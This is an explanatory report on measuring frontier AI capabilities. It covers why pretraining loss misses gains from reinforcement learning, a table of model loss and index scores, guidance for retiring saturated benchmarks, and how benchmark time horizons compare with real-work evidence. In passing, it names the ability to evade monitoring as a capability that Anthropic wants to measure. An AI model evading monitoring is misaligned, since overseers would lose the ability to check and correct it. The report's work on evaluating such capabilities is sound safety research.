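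Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic in December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But loss doesn't register what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets rewards for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index:

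| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the OpenAI models, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Kaplan also objects that developers could change their loss by organising training or formatting the test differently, and that a limit on loss might push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Different companies' figures aren't directly comparable either, because each company measures loss with its own code. Anthropic therefore wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

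These measures have different weaknesses, which is a good reason to use more than one. Loss can't saturate at 100%, but it doesn't reflect the effects of later training. The combined index does, but only for abilities that have a benchmark. The time horizon is the easiest to interpret but covers the narrowest range of work.

### Extending, replacing or retiring a test

| Situation | What to do |
| --- | --- |
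| The best models are near the top, but harder tasks of the same kind exist | Extend the test and keep some old tasks as a link |
| Most remaining failures are due to faulty tasks, or the answers have leaked | Replace the test, and don't join its scores to the old ones without rerunning models |
| Models have mastered the task | Retire the test from rankings, but use it to check that new versions haven't lost the ability |
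| Models score near the top on a test of a dangerous ability | Stop using it to argue that models are safe |
| No program or answer key can recognise good work | Use expert judgement and evidence from real work |

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to write down the conditions for revising or retiring a benchmark before releasing it. A designer who waits until the best models have all reached 95% will probably have no replacement ready. Akhtar and colleagues also want leaderboards to show how close together the top scores are.

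Test designers may have only months before models catch up with harder tasks. Suppose the best model has a horizon of 40 hours, and METR builds tasks that take people 160 hours. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will solve half of these tasks after two doublings, or about seven months. Having four people attempt each of 20 such tasks would take 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. Many people could work in parallel, but the amount of work explains why METR estimates the length of most long tasks instead of timing people.

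Saturation is a particular problem for safety decisions. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the models' abilities stay below some limit, which a test can't show once models pass nearly all of it. The post suggests measuring models on problems that nobody has solved. A solution would be strong evidence of ability, and contamination couldn't explain it. But such problems are less useful for ruling out an ability, because a model that fails to solve them may still be able to do a great deal of harm.

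### When to look at real work

Finding out what models do in actual jobs requires field evidence. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their staff use models. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from index scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation. Much of the rest is to be expected from METR's own warnings, since its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while the companies' research is messy and depends on knowledge built up over months. The comparison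 is a strong argument against using benchmark horizons to forecast how much of a job a model can take over, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

Developers hold most of the field evidence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how much of their AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power. Such figures can show changes that no benchmark would detect, but the causes of those changes are harder to identify than in a controlled test. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR found that progress on the company's index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought that AI had probably caused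 much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. More computing power or better ideas from Anthropic's staff could also have contributed, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's report make this hard for outsiders to check.
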